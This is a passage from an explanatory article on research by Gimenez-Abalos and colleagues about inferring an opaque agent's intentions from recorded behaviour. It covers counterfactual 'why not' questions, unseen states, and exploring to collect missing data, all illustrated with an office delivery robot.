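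Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous and may not be formally correct. But they argue that people do it constantly because it is practical, so attributions should be judged by whether they are useful, reliable and interpretable. This test suits someone who wants to predict the agent, since a prediction that the robot will charge can be right whether or not charging is its purpose. It is less suited to an accident investigator, who has to decide whether the harm was a goal or a side effect. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did not test how useful the explanations are to people, and Montese and colleagues planned such a study for the future.

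### Actions and situations without data

If the agent never took an action at a node, the graph has no edge for that action, and the program can't calculate how the action would affect any intention. To answer "Why didn't you do that?", Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest asking why the agent would do it and comparing the answer with the explanation for the action it took. This works only if the recordings contain enough examples of both actions. In the robot's short log, the intention to deliver is 1 after either action, so the comparison gives no reason to turn back. The researchers concede that a proper answer seems to require a causal model.

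Situations that never occurred in the recordings have no node, and so no intention. A complete model of the environment would provide both. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also defines intentions by whether an agent can reach a goal, but it starts from a Markov decision process, which includes the probable results of every action in every state.

Without such a model, someone with access to the environment can collect the missing data. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose a program that deliberately explores actions and states with few recordings. The office could do the same by sending the robot forward from the hall on a low battery 50 times, though it would have to rescue the robot about ten times. The results should change only the probabilities of what follows the action. Adding them to the counts of what the robot chooses would make the robot seem more inclined to take risks than it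 is.
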